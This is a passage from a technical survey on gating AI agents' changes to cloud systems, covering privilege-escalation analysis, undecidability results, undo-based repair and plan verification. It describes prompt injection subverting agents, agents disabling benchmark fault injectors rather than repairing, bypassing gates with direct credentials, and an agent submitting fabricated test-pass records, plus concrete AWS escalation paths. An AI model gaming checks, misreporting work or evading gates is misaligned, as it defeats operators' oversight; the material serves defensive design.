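The calculation is simple, but someone has to write its rules. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAC*, describe a tool whose rules come from a manual review of more than 14,000 AWS operations. They checked whether each operation can make permissions flow from one type of entity, such as a group, to another, such as a user, and found five categories.

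| Category | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | Attach a policy to oneself | 15 |
| Permission delegation | Have the CloudFormation service change a function's role | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | Add a user to a group | 6 |
| Code execution | Edit a function's code | 42 |
| Credential takeover | Create an access key for another user | 7 |

Each of the 219 templates lists the type of entity that permissions flow from, the type they flow to and the operations that can open the flow. In one template, for example, adding a user to a group opens a flow from the group to the user. Because each template covers every pair of entities of the right types, 219 are enough for the whole set of operations.

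TAC builds a graph of the entities in an account and marks each possible flow of permissions between them as enabled or disabled. For example, a flow from a group to a user is enabled if the user is already a member. TAC first spreads permissions along the enabled flows until nothing changes. It then lets the untrusted entity use its permissions to enable other flows, and spreads the permissions again. If the entity obtains the target permission, TAC reports the path. To keep the graph small, it ignores permissions other than the target that can't enable any flow.

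Hu and colleagues take their running example from the 2019 breach at Capital One, a US bank, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controls a virtual machine whose role can't read the stored files but is allowed to take on a second role that can. Spreading permissions along the enabled flows gives the machine only the right to take on the second role. Using that right opens a new flow that lets the machine read the files. Checking only what the machine can read at the start would therefore miss the problem.

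#### How TAC compares with earlier tools

Hu and colleagues tested TAC on 500 configurations written by a language model and checked by people, a public benchmark of 31 small configurations from the security firm Bishop Fox, and two real configurations from a cloud-security startup. The table shows the share of escalation paths each tool missed.

| Tool | 500 synthetic | 31 public | 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
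| TAC | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMapper | 12% | 29% | 100% |
| Pacu | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| Cloudsplaining | 26% | 39% | 100% |

PMapper follows only chains in which users and roles gain access to one another, so it misses paths that involve editing code. Pacu looks for 21 known patterns, and Cloudsplaining has a similarly short list. Both real configurations contain paths of at least five steps, which none of the three tools could follow. TAC took less than 40 seconds on the larger one, which has 251 entities, and under a second on most other configurations, so it is fast enough to check every proposed change.

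TAC's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the synthetic configurations drew on the same documented attacks as the templates and only two real configurations were tested. Every test configuration contained an escalation path, so the tests did not measure how often TAC would raise an alarm about a safe account. Hu and colleagues argue that it never does, because each reported path consists of documented actions whose conditions hold. But in their formal definition, each step uses only one permission. Without the "all of these" rules, a checker built from that definition could wrongly report a path for someone who is allowed to start virtual machines but not to give them roles.

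#### When part of the configuration is hidden

TAC also has a version for outside auditors whose clients don't want to reveal their full configuration. The client chooses which entities to disclose and can decline to answer TAC's queries about whether an entity holds a permission. After each "yes", TAC spreads the new permission through the graph. A neural network trained on 2,000 other configurations selects the next query, to find a path with as few queries as possible.

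On the synthetic set, the trained version missed 57% of the paths with 10 questions and 27% with 100, while the untrained version missed 65% with 100. The trained version found all 31 public paths with 20 questions and both real paths with 60.

If the client declines a question, this version continues as though the entity lacked the permission. That suits an auditor who wants a list of real problems, but a gate that made this assumption would admit changes with paths that depend on undisclosed permissions. A gate can enforce the invariant by assuming that every unknown permission is present. In this model, extra permissions never reduce what a principal can reach, so if no path appears under that assumption, none exists.

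Under the before-and-after rule, if the gate treats unknown permissions as present in both states, a path that exists only by assumption in the old state can hide a real new one. To prevent this, the gate would have to treat unknown permissions as absent before the change and present after it, which can block changes that have nothing to do with access. It is better for the gate to read the missing permissions where it can.

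### Searching for whole attacks

Attackers can have dangerous goals other than administrator rights. *CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) searches for six kinds of attack, including data theft and ransomware. It records the state as short statements such as "this user may take on this role" and "this role may delete this bucket". It then uses a planner, a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, to find the lowest-cost attack by a compromised user. In the ransomware example, the user can write to a bucket and take on a role that creates encryption keys. Together, these permissions let the user encrypt the company's files with a key that only the attacker controls.

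In the AWS configurations of 14 commercial organisations, the planner found 507 ordinary users whose accounts an attacker could use for at least one of the six attacks. Most of the attacks took only two or three actions. Three of the organisations were open to privilege escalation. Their configurations already break the invariant, so a gate there would have to start with the before-and-after rule.

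Some findings still need human judgement. In one organisation, many users could copy a bucket marked as sensitive into a public one, but its contents turned out to be synthetic data for software developers.

Planning covers more goals than TAC but takes more computation. Kazdagli and colleagues show that their version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The planner sometimes ran out of memory on large accounts, so the team had to divide them into groups of users. They also left out several less common services to keep the problem small, so the planner found only 19 of the 31 attacks in the Bishop Fox benchmark.

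#### Attacks that remove a restriction

TAC's calculation only ever adds permissions, but AWS policies can also deny access, and an attacker may be able to delete the denial. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, give an example with two departments. A bucket's policy lets only department 1 read its files and denies everyone else. An administrator in department 2 may manage that department's roles but can't change their own. An attacker with this administrator's credentials can still read the files in five steps:

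1. Create a new role for department 2.
2. Give the role full rights over S3.
3. Take on the role.
4. Delete the bucket's policy.
5. Read the files.

A checker that treats a denial as permanent can miss a path that opens when an untrusted principal removes the denial. A cautious checker would ignore any denial that such a principal could remove. It would also assume that a principal keeps every permission it has ever obtained, although in AWS gaining one permission can mean losing another. Both assumptions can make the checker refuse changes unnecessarily, but they don't make it miss paths.

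Shevrin and Margalit track the denials exactly. They use a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, and can run it on an edited copy of the configuration before anyone applies the edit. A security team at a large financial institution used the tool for 141 questions about who could reach a resource, and it found at least one route for 99 of them. Some of these routes were legitimate access, and Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half the findings needed fixing. For the other 42 questions, the search stopped at a fixed depth, usually 10 steps, so it did not rule out longer attacks.

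### Why no algorithm can answer the question for every system

Computer scientists studied this question long before cloud computing. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents the state as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists that user's or program's rights over that object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or deleting rights or by creating or destroying users and objects.

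"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) examines whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into an access-table cell that lacks it. It also describes a check for an owner to make before granting someone access. The owner adds the proposed right to the table, removes the people they trust not to pass it on, and tests whether the right could spread further. A gate runs the same check on the state an agent's change would produce, leaving only the untrusted principals.

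Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting table. Their proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape. Each user in the table stands for one square of the tape and owns the user for the next square. The rights a user has over itself record the symbol on its square and, if the machine is reading that square, the machine's state. Each command carries out one move, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user. A particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will ever stop, so none can decide in every case whether the right will appear.

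Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the undecidability result stands. They also proved undecidability for the narrower question of whether a particular user can gain a particular right over a particular object.

#### What makes the practical question answerable

Fixing the rules in advance, as a cloud provider does, is not enough to avoid the problem. Harrison and colleagues showed that the question is undecidable even for one specific set of commands. Two further restrictions are needed:

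- **No new users or objects.** This makes the question decidable, but it is still PSPACE-complete, as hard as the general policy problem with wildcards.
- **Rights accumulate and never disappear.** On its own, this restriction doesn't help either. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture notes, lists the question as undecidable in this case too.

With a fixed set of rules and both restrictions, the calculation is quick because it can only fill in a table of limited size. TAC's largest real configuration has 251 entities and 2,826 permissions, which makes about 709,000 possible pairs. Each round adds at least one pair or ends the calculation. Other restricted systems are also easy to analyse. Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one in the same year, 1976, that can be analysed in time proportional to its size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*.

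People create new roles in real accounts, and a checker can often handle this with a single rule instead of modelling the new role. AWS warns that anyone who can create a role and attach any policy to it can increase their own permissions, so the checker can treat that combination as administrator rights. Shevrin and Margalit instead reserve a fixed number of placeholders for resources that the attacker creates, so their tool would miss an attack that needs more new resources than that.

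### How a missing rule becomes a missed path

If the checker in Dana's example has no rule for editing a function's code, it traces her path only as far as the permission to edit, both before and after the agent's change. It finds the same set of reachable permissions both times, so the gate admits the change without a warning. The checker also misses every longer path that passes through a function's code.

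Such gaps are common. By December 2025, Datadog Security Labs had documented 65 ways to escalate privileges in AWS, and 27 of them went undetected by every open-source tool it evaluated. Some of the missed routes closely resemble known ones. For example, several tools might be expected to cover the route that uses CloudFormation to create a stack, a group of resources, with a powerful role. Nobody had previously documented a variation that creates a set of stacks instead. Amazon also keeps adding services, which can bring new routes. TAC's templates need the same upkeep, because even a review of every operation becomes incomplete when Amazon adds another.

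Operators can reduce the risk by choosing a cautious default for operations that nobody has reviewed. One such default, based on Google Cloud's warning, is to assume that anyone who can modify a resource that has a role also gains the role's rights. An unnecessary rule makes the gate refuse some harmless changes, but this is safer than risking that an agent hands out administrator rights because a rule is missing. Engineers can also test a checker on deliberately vulnerable accounts. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* describes more than 100 test environments, most of them for privilege escalation, but these can reveal only gaps in the coverage of known routes.

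Off-the-shelf products increasingly include this kind of analysis. Datadog flags ordinary roles with a direct path to an administrator, and Prowler, a cloud-security scanner, maps permissions as a graph to find chains that individual checks miss. To gate changes with such a tool, an operator has to run it on the predicted state as well as on the live account.

Some routes to administrator rights depend on data that no permission graph includes. Datadog Security Labs notes that people with permission to list an account's functions often find passwords and keys in the functions' settings, so a permission that looks read-only can lead to another principal's rights. If an agent pastes an administrator's key into a setting that Dana can read, she gains administrator rights even though no role, policy or group has changed. To catch this, the gate also has to scan the proposed settings for credentials.

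## Placing the check between the agent and the system

Checking the resulting state protects a system only if the agent cannot change the system without going through the check. Protection also depends on what happens after the check finds a violation.

### One change from proposal to live system

Take the agent that tries to repair Dana's monthly-report function by giving it the ops-admin role. With Terraform, its proposal could go through these steps:

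1. The agent edits the configuration file and submits the edit to the gate. It has no credentials for applying the edit itself.
2. The gate runs Terraform's plan and adds live settings that the plan leaves out, such as who may edit the function's code. Together these give the predicted state.
3. The gate tests its rules on that state and refuses the change because of the new path to administrator rights.
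4. The gate returns the path to the agent, which submits a narrower change. The gate repeats steps 2 and 3, and this proposal passes.
5. The gate confirms that the settings it relied on have not changed since it read them, then applies the plan.

In step 5, the gate has to apply the same plan it tested. If it approves the file and another program then makes a new plan from that file, the new plan may contain changes the gate didn't test. Terraform can avoid this by saving a plan and applying the saved copy.

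### Why the gate stands outside the agent

An operator could write the rules into the agent's prompt, but the agent may not follow them. David Richardson, vice president for AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, told VentureBeat that prompt injection and poisoned data can still easily subvert an agent's reasoning. AWS therefore put its policy check between the agent and its tools. The check is a separate program that never interprets text as instructions, so planted text that makes a model disregard its rules has no effect on it.

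The program that runs the check, or gate, should hold the only credentials that can make the change, and the agent should have read access at most. If the agent also has a key that can make changes, it can call the cloud provider directly and bypass the check. *AOI* (2026) describes a cloud-repair system in which one component runs read-only diagnosis and another makes changes through a gate. Shashi Bellamkonda, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that the tools behind the gate must also match their descriptions. If a tool described as "read a file" can also delete one, the gate will treat a deletion as a read.

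The agent must also be unable to alter the gate. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in two benchmarks for repairing cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The programs that cause the failures run as identifiable containers in the cluster the agent is meant to repair, so the agent can find and disable them instead of repairing anything. An agent with broad write access to a cluster could also disable a gate that runs there.

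Finally, the gate is easier to build if the agent can submit only simple requests. A shell command can contain loops, pipes and other commands, and its effect may depend on all of them. STRATUS, a cloud-repair system covered below, rejects these and accepts one command at a time for Kubernetes' command-line tool. It also rejects commands that open an interactive session. Without these restrictions, 10.5% of the commands it ran with GPT-4o would have made it hang.

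### Responding to a violation

The simplest response to a failed check is to refuse the change. This keeps the system in its current state, but the agent may not know how to continue. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared several guardrails on customer-service tasks for an online shop. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 53.5% of the tasks without a guardrail and between 35.1% and 44.7% with a guardrail, depending on which of three existing guardrails it used. Rule violations fell only from 17 to between 13 and 16.

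A gate can return the counterexample and let the agent repair its proposal. In Chauhan's tests, this kind of feedback doubled the share of Terraform files that Claude Opus 4.6 repaired. A useful message identifies the part of the change that caused the violation. However, a full attack path also shows the agent which roles and permissions to combine, and an attacker who has planted instructions in the agent could use that information. If this is a concern, the gate can return only the setting to change and keep the full path for the security team.

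Some violations need human judgement. In Richardson's example, a customer-service agent may grant refunds of up to $100 and has to pass larger ones to a person. This works if escalations are rare. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, writes that many users think human review defeats the purpose of automation because the agents keep waiting for approval. Bellamkonda warns that people who approve every action start to miss things. A reviewer can make a better decision about one counterexample than about a plan with hundreds of lines, so the gate should show the counterexample first.

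The last option is to make the change, measure the result and undo it if the result is bad. This removes the need to predict the state, but whether it is safe depends on the action. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) cites a theory that grades actions in four classes:

- Idempotent: repeating the action has no further effect, as with turning off a switch that is already off.
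- Reversible: the earlier state can return exactly, as when an operator restores a function's old role.
- Compensable: a second action makes up for the first, as a refund does for a charge.
- Irreversible: nothing makes up for the action, as when strangers have copied customer data.

Undoing works well for reversible actions and may be acceptable for compensable ones, but the gate has to allow or block irreversible actions before they run. Idempotence makes an action, such as deleting a file, safe to retry after a lost connection, but it does not make the action safe to perform.

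The undo record also has to survive a crash. *Four conditions* describes DeepSeek Harness, which keeps its session log in the same process as its tools. When the experimenters introduced faults, the harness lost every affected session. A gate that stores the record outside the agent's process can still undo a half-finished task after the agent fails.

### Grouping changes into a transaction

A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Databases offer transactions, and a gate can use them to test several changes together. The changes in an agent's task are harder to group. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains that one task may edit local files, add rows to a database, update a configuration and call a web service, and that each system has its own way of tracking versions or none at all.

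The paper proposes giving each task an identifier used across every system and logging each tool call under it, so that an orchestrator can later reverse every write the task made. The orchestrator restores a snapshot where the system keeps versions and runs a compensating action where it doesn't. Restoring a snapshot of the whole system would also erase other agents' work, so the log has to show which writes belong to which task. The paper leaves open whether to reverse a whole task or a single call, and when to let the agent repair a partial result instead.

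#### Unsafe states on the way to a safe one

Suppose a company wants to reuse a storage bucket that holds customer files for a public website. The agent has to move the files to a private bucket and open this one to everyone. The final state is safe whichever step comes first. But if the agent opens the bucket first, anyone can download the customer files until it has moved them. A gate that also tests the intermediate state accepts the change only if the agent moves the files first.

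When there are more steps, the gate can search for a safe order. If the steps are independent, the state depends only on which of them are complete. Ten steps can run in 3,628,800 orders but have only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of complete and incomplete steps. The gate tests the invariant once for each combination, then looks for a sequence of safe combinations in which each adds one completed step to the last.

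Sometimes no such route exists. For example, an agent may need to switch a service from database A to database B when the service must always have exactly one main database. Promoting B first creates two main databases, while demoting A first leaves none. The operator can use a command that makes both changes at once, if the system has one, or add a preparatory step, such as pausing all writes, and allow an exception during the pause. Whether an exception is acceptable depends on the harm it could cause. A minute without a main database causes a temporary outage, but if customer files are public for a minute, someone may be able to copy them all.

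### STRATUS: acting first and undoing failures

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses apply-and-undo to repair failures in live cloud services without human approval. One agent detects the failure, a second diagnoses it, a third repairs it and a fourth undoes repairs that don't work. Ordinary program code controls which agent runs next. Only the repair and undo agents can change the system.

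STRATUS gives each state s a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Each repair is a transaction with three steps:

1. Record the current state, s.
2. Run up to 20 commands, which lead to a new state, s′.
3. Keep the changes if μ(s′) ≤ μ(s). Otherwise, undo them and return to s.

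Chen and colleagues call the resulting property transactional no-regression, which means that after any number of transactions, the severity is no higher than when STRATUS detected the failure. The proof uses the same induction as for the gate, except that STRATUS undoes a transaction where the gate would refuse a change. STRATUS tests this before-and-after rule on the measured state instead of a predicted one.

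The guarantee covers only the states between transactions, as three of the paper's examples show.

| Repair | Severity during the transaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Kept |
| Stop a service, patch it and restart it | 15 → 22 → 11 | Kept |
| The same, with a faulty software image | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

Chen and colleagues describe the middle values as hidden because the other agents never see them, though customers still experience them. In the last case, the severity doubles before STRATUS undoes the repair. The limit of 20 commands keeps this period short, but nothing limits how high the severity can go. That may be acceptable when a service is already failing, but it would be a poor way to enforce "no customer data is publicly readable".

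#### How undo works, and what it assumes

The undo agent uses a stack, a list from which it takes the newest entry first. Before each change, STRATUS records the action and the current state of the affected resource. Suppose the repair agent patches a deployment twice. The stack then holds state 1, recorded before the first patch, and above it state 2, recorded before the second. The undo agent restores state 2 and then state 1, so the deployment ends where it began. In the opposite order, it would end in state 2, with the first patch still in place. Kubernetes makes this practical because an operator can submit an earlier description of a resource and let the system change the resource to match.

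STRATUS blocks actions it cannot undo, such as deleting a namespace, which holds a group of resources. It makes some other actions reversible, for example by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact restoration is difficult when applications keep their own data or interact with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive actions.

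The proof also assumes that only one agent writes at a time. A lock enforces this within STRATUS, but it does not stop engineers or other automation from making changes. If an engineer edits the same deployment during a transaction, undoing the transaction could erase that edit.

The severity score is a weighted sum, so enough cleared alerts can offset a new broken commitment. It also has no term for security. In Dana's case, giving the function the ops-admin role would clear the error and lower the severity, so STRATUS's rule would keep the change. An operator who wants the system to stay both secure and healthy needs an access check before the change and a health check after it.

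A health check can miss a fault if it reads the wrong part of the state. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service had started with the wrong program file. All its containers appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS detected the fault because it also sent requests to the service, and it then found and replaced the file.

#### Success rates

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench. The table shows the share of problems solved.

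| System | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS with one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

STRATUS solved nine AIOpsLab problems with undo and three without it, because failed repairs that were not undone left the system harder to fix. Undo made no difference on ITBench, where STRATUS solved eight of the problems by restarting containers. This cleared the faults only because of how the benchmark had introduced them. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not work on real failures that persist, such as a bad configuration.

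These results come from small benchmarks and an old model. Clark and colleagues, some of whom also worked on STRATUS, later ran STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 90 problems. It repaired 78.5% of the failures, the highest rate of any agent they tested, which they credit to undo and retry. But Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, repaired 75.6%. When they added brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS repaired 61.1% and Claude Code 76.3%. On 13 problems with new types of failure, such as disk errors, STRATUS repaired 59.0% without disturbances and 30.8% with them.

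This comparison suggests that strong models can repair most of these failures without STRATUS's transaction system, though it does not measure the effect of undo because the two agents differ in many ways. If so, the stronger argument for undo is that it limits damage from failed repairs, which a success rate doesn't measure.

### Soteria: checking the whole plan before the first call

Soteria, the system by He and colleagues, tries to rule out failed attempts before anything runs. The agent first writes a plan in a small formal language. The plan is a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose arrows are tool calls, each with a condition for taking it. An automated program verifier called Dafny then checks three properties:

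- Every call meets its tool's precondition, such as a valid payment method.
- The plan cannot get stuck before it reaches an end point.
- Every possible run of the plan follows the policy.

One plan for cancelling a flight looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if that was 24 hours ago or less. Its two branches, "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours", cover every case, so the plan cannot get stuck. If they were "less than" and "more than", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would match neither. The plan still fails the policy check because it doesn't have the agent confirm that the passenger has not yet flown any part of the trip, which the airline also requires. Soteria returns this finding to the planner, which can revise the plan up to eight times. If no version passes every check, Soteria uses the version that passed the most checks.

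Dafny uses the tool's contract to predict what a call will return. The contract includes a postcondition, which states what holds after the call. At run time, a monitor checks each call against the policy before the call runs, then compares the result with the postcondition. If the result violates the postcondition, Soteria aborts the run, because the contract was wrong and any proof that used it may be wrong too. Aborting does not reverse calls that have already run.

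Most of Soteria's policy rules concern the history of calls, not the resulting state. One requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. If a model guesses the right amount without a lookup, the database ends up in the same state as if it had done the lookup, so an invariant on the state could not detect the violation. Other rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor that checks one call at a time can block a bad write, but it can't ensure the later read happens. Soteria checks for that read in the plan and again at the end of the task.

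#### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested four models on tasks from an airline, an online shop and Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. Each cell shows the success rate of the best alternative, followed by Soteria's. The alternatives include an agent with no guardrail.

| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Shop (114 tasks) | Toolathlon (43 tasks) |
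|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria had no rule violations in any of these tests, but its monitor blocks calls using the same rules that define a violation. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones. The absence of violations therefore shows that enforcement worked, but it is little evidence that the rules were complete.

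In the airline tests, agents with verified plans but no monitor still broke rules 12 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 times with Gemini 3 Flash, because they did not always follow their plans. Adding the monitor reduced both counts to zero. It also raised the success rate from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash, which supports the idea that an agent can recover from a refusal if it has a verified plan to return to.

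When the planner could use ready-made parts for standard procedures such as refunds, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the allowed number of revisions, compared with 38 of 60 without those parts. On the airline tasks, Soteria raised the cost of using Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 per task with no guardrail to $0.80, mainly because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies.

On Toolathlon, the rules prevented Claude Opus 4.6 from completing some tasks. It completed 30.2% with no guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria, but it broke rules in more than half of the tasks it completed without the guardrail.

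### What deployed products evaluate

Cloud providers now sell gates that sit between an agent and its tools. AWS's AgentCore Policy checks each tool call against rules written in Cedar, and S&P Global (2026) describes a feature that generates these rules from plain language. The rule in Richardson's refund example checks the amount in the call, so it would also allow three $90 refunds to one customer, for the same reason that separate spending limits let two agents exceed a shared budget. To prevent this, the rule needs the customer's running refund total as an input.

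AWS Greenlight, released in preview in December 2026, also analyzes the rules before they take effect. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), the service denies access to every tool and network destination that a team has not approved. A language model drafts rules from the company's documents and logs, and automated reasoning checks them for conflicts. Before approving a change to the rules, the team can see which recorded calls the change would block. Greenlight then deploys the rules to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Either one checks every call.

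The analyst Frank Dickson told CBINEWS that Greenlight adds three things to AgentCore Policy. Its solver searches the possible orders of tool calls for one that breaks a rule. Its rules can depend on what has already happened in the task. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) similarly reports that Greenlight can find combinations of access that would allow an unintended action.

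This addresses part of the problem that per-action checks have with combinations. If an agent may both read customer records and send email to any address, the analysis can flag the pair before the agent has done either. But the result depends on what Greenlight knows about the system. CBINEWS lists several limits from AWS's documentation and Dickson's account of it:

- The analysis assumes that tools report their actions correctly. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover the mistake.
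- The service does not know who is an administrator unless a rule or a tool call provides that fact.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling.
- The permission check covers only the gateway the team names, so the agent may still be able to reach another one.
- Some questions produce no conclusion.

For example, Greenlight could miss Dana's path to administrator rights unless someone supplied the fact that she can edit the function's code. An AWS director told Millward that the service provides "100 percent enforcement". That can be true of the rules as written even when they lack such facts.

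Google's semantic governance policies, in preview since November 2026, use a language model as a judge to compare each proposed tool call with a company's plain-language rules and the user's request. In an example from *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026), a finance agent may send unreleased results only to addresses inside the company. The judge allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to try to delete a folder of drafts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

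That last case needs no formal rule about drafts, which is an advantage over the other systems. The judge's verdicts may vary, however, and Google advises customers to test it without enforcement first. The judge also does not evaluate responses that the model streams piece by piece. It takes its facts from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so an operator has to write a fact such as the date of the earnings release into those instructions. If the date changes and nobody updates the instructions, the judge will use the old date.

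As these reports describe them, none of these three products computes the state the system would be in after a call. The two research systems differ from the products and from each other.

| System | What it evaluates | Does it compute the resulting state? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Policy | Each call, against Cedar rules | No |
| AWS Greenlight | Possible sequences of calls in advance, then each call | No |
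| Google's semantic governance policies | Each call, against written rules and the user's request | No |
| Soteria | The plan in advance, then each call and its result | Only in part: it predicts tool results from their contracts |
| STRATUS | The system's measured health after a group of commands | No, it measures the state after the change |

A rule engine run on a Terraform plan tests a computed state, as does a Kubernetes admission check, although each covers only part of the system. An operator can combine this kind of check with a gate on the agent's tool calls, such as AgentCore Policy or Greenlight. The agent's gateway would offer a single tool for changing the cloud account, called "submit a change", and refuse every other write. That tool would compute the resulting state and test the invariants before using its own credentials to apply the change. The gate would determine whether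 the agent may submit a change at all, and the state check would determine whether each change is safe.

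## Where the invariants come from and how complete they are

A gate can test only the invariants that someone gives it. The Amazon engineers who built Zelkova found that writing specifications limited the tool's use more than solving the formulas did. Originally, a developer wrote an access policy, a security engineer wrote a specification of acceptable access, and Zelkova returned yes or no. Most AWS customers were never going to do this, because they would have had to decide what mattered, express it in logic and interpret a result that didn't show whether the specification itself was right.

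Amazon therefore stopped asking most customers for specifications and instead gave them built-in definitions or lists of facts to judge. Zelkova went from a thousand solver queries a day to a billion over five years, during which solvers also improved. An operator who puts a gate in front of an agent faces the same problem of supplying the rules.

### Rules from providers, standards and past failures

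A provider's built-in rules take the least effort to use, followed by templates and then rules written from scratch. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, mentions a set of templates in AWS Config, a service that audits resource settings. The customer fills in the blanks and Zelkova runs the check. Built-in rules and templates cover what many customers have in common, but Amazon cannot know that a bucket called acme-data holds invoices, or that one business partner is supposed to read them.

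Invariants can also come from published standards. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that keeps a software project's requirements, design and test evidence in one structured document and checks every proposed edit before saving it. Projects can import sets of rules called guidebooks. Gorinevski's company uses twelve guidebooks containing 128 rules. 72 of the rules come from eight compliance frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the US health-privacy law HIPAA. The rest cover engineering practice, company-wide requirements and chip design. In one case, the system blocked a project from delivering a feature because the project had listed no tests for it. The rule requiring tests came from an imported guidebook, and the project had never defined it itself.

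That rule checks whether the feature lists a test file, so a file full of useless tests would satisfy it. Much of a standard's requirements are matters of judgement, and a rule can check only for the recorded evidence that good judgement should produce.

Some of Nidus's rules came from failures. An agent working on chip designs kept skipping the required simulation and other checks, and each failed run wasted $100 to $150 of cloud computing. Gorinevski turned the written procedure into a rule that blocks a delivery if evidence from any earlier step is missing. Another agent submitted records of passed tests for features it had never tested. The system now runs the tests itself and stores a digital fingerprint of the test files with the result. Rules like these address problems that have actually occurred, but each is added only after the damage is done, which is acceptable for a wasted simulation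 run but much more serious for leaked customer data.

Nidus can also draft such rules automatically. It groups rejected edits by type. When one type becomes frequent, it generates a candidate rule, tries it on a copy of the current document and leaves it for an agent to commit. If the rules protect something valuable, a person should approve them instead of the agent, because the agent has no reason to notice that a rule is too weak.

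### Stedi: encoding a promise to customers

Stedi sells software components that store and process customer data. It promises that only the customer who owns the data can access it, and that Stedi's own staff never can. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) explain in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* how they turned this promise into formulas for Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver.

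People at Stedi act only through roles, so the analyzer checks what each role can do. It merges all the policies on a role into one policy. An engineer then writes a test permission, for example "read and write any object in S3", and the solver searches for a request that the test permission includes but the role does not, and for a request that both include.

| Is there a request in the test that the role lacks? | Is there a request in the test that the role has? | Result |
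|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Allowed: the role can do everything in the test |
| Yes | No | Prohibited: the role can do nothing in the test |
| Yes | Yes | Inconclusive: the role can do part of it |
| No | No | Inconclusive: the test permission is empty |

Without the last row, if an engineer mistakenly wrote a test permission that grants nothing, every role would appear to be prohibited from using it.

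When the team ran the read-and-write test on roles that don't belong to customers, they expected three roles to come out as allowed and the rest as prohibited. One role, which could read every object but not write any, came out as inconclusive.

The promise is meant to rule out a role like that, but the role is not in the "allowed" category because the test covered reading and writing together. A gate that rejected only "allowed" roles would have accepted it. To match the English sentence, the invariant has to require "prohibited" for every staff role, and either test reading and writing separately or reject anything inconclusive. Jeon and colleagues treat inconclusive roles as candidates for investigation, and say that this category led to most of their improvements. The analyzer does not report which part of a policy made the result inconclusive, so staff have to guess and try again.

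The encoded rule is narrower than the promise in other ways too. It leaves out conditions, and it covers the policies on roles but not those on resources. If someone opened a customer's bucket to an employee's account through the bucket's own policy, the analyzer would not detect it. The analyzer also does not search for chains in which an employee takes on one role after another until one reaches customer data. Stedi avoids that search by copying its organisation-wide restrictions into each customer's account and checking only the roles there. The promise then depends partly on these copies, so a gate has to protect them from an agent's edits.

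Speed was a smaller problem. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, half the checks took under 58 milliseconds and 90% took under 265, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds.

### Stratified abstraction: listing facts for a person to judge

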